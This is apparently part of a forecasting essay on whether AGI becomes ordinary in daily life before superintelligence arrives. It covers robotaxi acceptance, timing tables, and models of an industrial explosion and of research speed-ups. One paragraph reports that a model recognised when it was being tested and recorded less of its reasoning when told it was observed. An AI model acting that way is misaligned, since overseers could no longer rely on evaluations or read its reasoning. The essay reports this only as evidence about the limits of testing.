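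Waymo's waiting lists allow a fairer comparison. In cities where it admits people gradually, researchers could compare people who have taken their first ride with those still waiting, since both groups wanted to ride. If Waymo admitted people at random, a difference between the groups would be good evidence that access changes minds. It would also help to survey the same people before and after their first ride, but researchers would need to track opinion among non-riders over the same period, because news of a crash or of California's freeway ban could change everyone's view at once.

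Even a large effect among volunteers wouldn't show the effect on people who never wanted a ride. Those people matter in forecasting whether AGI will be part of daily life because they vote on what a city buys and see the cars on their streets.

Experience with chatbots gives little support to the idea that familiarity leads people to accept ever more capable AI. More than a billion people now use AI, yet two-thirds of Americans think it is moving too fast. The people who signed the July statement work with AI every day and still wanted a way to slow it down. Familiarity may still make people more accepting, since opposition might have been even stronger without it, and AI company employees know about risks that ordinary users never see. But people can depend on the current version of a technology while opposing the next one.

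### Why trust in a taxi may not extend to AGI

A robotaxi does one job. Passengers can tell within minutes whether it drives well, and regulators can count its crashes per million miles. An AGI that ran a city's services would make many kinds of decisions, some with effects that appeared only years later. Millions of safe taxi rides would be almost no evidence of how an AGI would set a budget or respond to a flood.

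Testing also becomes less reliable as AI grows more capable. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time when outside researchers were testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model recognises the test.

People also have less choice about AGI than about robotaxis. Someone who dislikes robotaxis can call a human driver, but an employee cannot easily opt out of a system their company has adopted, and a resident cannot choose a different traffic department. AGI could also threaten the job of almost anyone asked to approve it, not just the jobs of drivers. Groups can also refuse AI on behalf of individuals. For example, a school board can ban chatbots from its classrooms even if most pupils use them at home.

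People could still come to accept AI in one role after another if each step was small and useful. A city that trusted AI to time its traffic lights might let it direct buses, then ambulances, without voting on AGI. The best evidence for this would be a city that gave an AI system more authority after using it for several years, and whose voters then re-elected the officials responsible.

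## Whether AGI would become ordinary before superintelligence overtook it

Suppose AGI becomes ordinary L years after it arrives, by a threshold such as a tenth of trips or half of households, and superintelligence arrives G years after AGI. People will live with ordinary AGI before superintelligence exists only if L is less than G, and that period will last G − L years.

The everyday-AGI forecast requires AGI to become ordinary by the end of 2039. That leaves ten years if a company builds AGI at the start of 2030, but at most four if it succeeds in 2036. The forecast could still come true if ASI arrived in the meantime, because any ASI also meets the definition of AGI.

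### Four ways the dates could fall

The table assumes that AGI arrives at the start of 2030. The values of L and G are illustrative.

| | ASI arrives | AGI becomes ordinary | Ordinary AGI before ASI | Ordinary by the end of 2039? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 4 years, G = 20 years | 2050 | 2034 | 16 years | Yes |
| L = 4 years, G = 3 years | 2033 | 2034 | None | Yes |
| L = 15 years, G = 20 years | 2050 | 2045 | 5 years | No |
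| L = 15 years, G = 3 years | 2033 | 2045 | None | No |

ASI follows AGI within five years and AGI becomes ordinary by 2039 only when L and G are both short. Even then, changing either number by a year or two could reverse the order.

If AGI spreads quickly and ASI is far off, a teenager in 2045 will have grown up with much the same AGI her parents first used, and schools and courts will have had years to write rules for it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes a similarly calm period in a scenario where progress stops short of AGI. In that scenario, by 2029 small models run on phones, doctors check AI diagnoses against their own judgement, and people regard AI as one more tool. The scenario assumed progress would level off by late 2026, which did not happen, but a long gap between AGI and ASI would give people the same time to adapt.

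If both L and G are short, a family gets its first AGI helper in 2034, when some companies already have something far better. The family might have to get used to new medicines, products and kinds of fraud all at once.

If both are long, most people in 2040 would use AGI mainly through a screen. It would do much of the work in software firms and banks, but people would still drive buses.

Daily life would be strangest if L were long and G were short. In 2036, someone might wait for that same bus while reading about a cancer drug that an ASI designed in an afternoon but that doctors will spend years testing.

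L also varies by setting. If a company put AGI into a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already use, it could become ordinary in homes within months. Cities might need 15 years to hand over traffic control and waste collection to AGI. If G were three years, AGI would be ordinary at home before ASI arrived, but not in these city services.

The estimates of the gap used earlier to calculate the chance of ASI by 2040 also give a chance that ordinary AGI comes first:

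| Source of the estimate for G | If L is 4 years | If L is 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | 85% | 60% |
| Scott Alexander | 69% | 47% |
| Illustrative fast case | 28% | Under 10% |

L is harder to estimate. The survey of AI researchers put the automation of all labour 69 years after machines outperform people at every task, but that gap is a poor measure of L. According to Sarma and colleagues, a survey one year earlier had put both dates later and 104 years apart, and nothing about adoption can have changed that much in a year.

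The percentages also assume that L stays the same however capable AI becomes. Advanced AI might shorten it by building the necessary machines itself.

### The case for an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace those workers and build more robots and factories, so that the system copies itself about once a year with today's physical technology. In the third stage, tiny machines build things at very small scales. The tenfold gain is a lot to expect from better-directed workers, but the robot stage rests on more detailed calculations.

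Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. They show, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and all its output went into expansion:

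doubling time = ln 2 ÷ g

Here g is the value of new equipment and buildings that each dollar's worth of existing ones produces in a year, after paying for materials and wear. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder puts g at about 0.56 if factories keep their present hours and 0.79 if they run nearly nonstop. Those figures give doubling times of 15 and 10.5 months. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double about every 20 months.

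Today's economy grows far more slowly because there are no spare workers to staff extra factories. Binder expects robots to remove that limit cheaply. A $30,000 robot that replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The calculation assumes no new technology and no ASI, so if Binder is right, AGI alone could shorten L. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* considers how factories designed without human workers could grow even faster.

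The start would be slower, because the United States makes many consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. In a simple calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the economy doubles in about five years if 13% of American output is diverted to robot factories, and in about twelve if only 0.1% is.

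Tens of millions of capable robots could do more than a tenth of American work, but most would be in factories and on building sites. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. The boom might therefore make families wait longer for a household robot.

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), objected that the analyses show an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The objection is fair, because the tables cannot show when robots will be good enough. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, but an AI could meet DeepMind's definition of AGI without being able to do every remote job. The boom might therefore begin years after the first AGI, and L would include that wait.

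### What cannot be hurried

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. A simple formula shows how waiting slows growth. If every new machine or building starts work d years after someone pays for it, then:

g = 0.79 × e^(−g × d)

| Delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months |
| 1 year | 17 months |
| 2 years | 22 months |
| 5 years | 35 months |

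A five-year delay might be three years of permitting and two of construction. Even with that delay, output would double about every three years, compared with every 28 years at ordinary growth of 2.5% a year. But the initial wait matters more for daily life than the doubling time. If AGI arrived in 2030, no project started in response would open before 2035, halfway through the decade.

Binder replies that strict rules in one place would send the factories elsewhere, because the profits would be enormous. This is a good argument about the world's total output but a much weaker one about daily life, because Boston's rules could still prevent driverless buses there even if Texas had robot factories.

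Metals are unlikely to stop the expansion. Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would eventually take two to three times as much equipment per tonne, but mining is only about 1% of output. Energy is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times as large by today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

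Readers of Part 1 raised advanced chips as another bottleneck, because the factories that make them are complex and their equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but acknowledged he had not studied the problem in detail. That is not much reassurance, because one missing part can stop a production line.

Some jobs may also resist automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that such "weak links" restrain growth. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could move to the remaining tasks. Many would lack the skills, but even if only a quarter could do the work, production could grow fivefold.

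Experiments set another limit. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI might quickly propose a new biological mechanism, but that confirming it depends on how fast chemical reactions run and organisms grow.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, published a model in November of how much greater intelligence helps. A simulated agent makes progress by testing ideas. A more intelligent agent chooses better ideas, but each test takes just as long:

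chance of choosing a useful idea = β + (1 − β) × r

The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best idea instead of guessing, and r is the share of ideas that would work. Luuk gives a superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and an ordinary one 0.1.

| Share of ideas that would work | Superintelligent agent chooses well | Ordinary agent chooses well | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 times |
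| 5% | 90.5% | 14.5% | 6.2 times |
| 1% | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 times |

The speed-up can never exceed 9, the ratio of the two intelligence levels. In the full simulation, it was only 1.8 when the remaining tasks were easy, because even guesses often worked. It rose to 7.5 when three-quarters of the ideas were useless, and to 8.9 for physical research, where an even larger share of ideas were useless and there was little prior knowledge.

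The superintelligent agent's speed-up over the ordinary agent could grow without it finishing sooner. When Luuk added the useless ideas to the easy tasks, the speed-up grew because the ordinary agent became much slower, while the superintelligent agent went from 12 steps to 13. Each test in the physical simulation took 100 times as long as in the digital one, so even a perfect chooser took about 95 times as long to finish. In the digital simulation, adding required approvals to ten steps cut the speed-up from 8.6 to 2.8.

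These numbers are not forecasts for real AI. The ceiling of 9 comes from Luuk's choice of 0.1 for the ordinary agent, and the speed-up reached 55 when the comparison was with a much weaker agent. The model also leaves out discovery by reasoning alone. Intelligence cannot make a test quicker in the model, though a real ASI might design a faster one.

The reasoning still applies well to adoption. A city that wants an AGI to run its traffic lights already knows most of the steps, such as agreeing a contract, connecting the equipment and training staff. This resembles Luuk's easy case, where choosing the next step better saves little time. ASI would help far more with finding a better battery than with getting a city council to approve one. It would shorten L substantially only if it made the steps faster or unnecessary.

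### One transformation or many

Comparing L with G treats AGI as a single technology that society either absorbs in time or doesn't. Genewein and colleagues suggest that "a series of transformative societal changes" may describe the transition better, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field after another. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to stall before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into weak ASI than to stop at the human level. In either case, AGI might never be the best AI available for long.

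They also expect what they call Cognitive Industrialization, in which the mental work that today's best models can do becomes a cheap commodity, even if the models stop improving. Everyday AI would then lag behind the best AI. With a five-year lag, people in 2038 would be using the AI of 2033, even if companies had since built better systems. AGI could therefore become part of daily life after ASI arrives and still be useful, much as older phones are.

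Alternatively, AI could advance quickly inside companies while streets and homes hardly change. AI researchers can adopt AI quickly because much of their work is digital, they are keen to use new tools, and no city has to approve those tools. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were producing far more code than before, while most American businesses did not use AI. Even in November only about one American trip in 10,000 was in a Waymo. So far, the evidence fits this pattern better than a series of transformations.

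AI companies need paying customers to fund their research, which may limit how far the gap grows between the most advanced AI and the AI people use in daily life. This pushes companies to release better software, but it does little to speed up the replacement of buses or water pipes.

Economic statistics showed no general take-off by mid-2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 signs of explosive growth in the United States. Seven were neutral, including growth in output, productivity and total energy use. Three, including electricity generation, gave mild evidence of a take-off. The two strong signals were the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both began rising long before modern AI, and the tracker counts a long-running trend as evidence if it continues, so neither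 shows that AI has changed the economy's direction.

Future observations could favour each of the four combinations:

| | ASI soon after AGI | ASI long after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI spreads quickly** | Factory robots, electricity generation and driverless trips surge while the best models improve ever faster | AI does a growing share of work by itself while the best models level off on independent tests |
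| **AGI spreads slowly** | AI solves hard problems in many fields, but output, productivity and energy use grow at their usual rates | The best models level off, and most businesses still use AI for only a few tasks |

Orders for machine tools and applications to build power stations would give the earliest warning of an industrial explosion, because they come years before the extra output. A forecaster could tell a series of transformations from a race inside companies by measuring how long each new ability takes to go from a company's first internal use to use by a tenth of the public. Society is keeping up if that time keeps shrinking for physical services as well as for chatbots. If it shrinks only for chatbots, AI is changing digital services much faster than physical ones.
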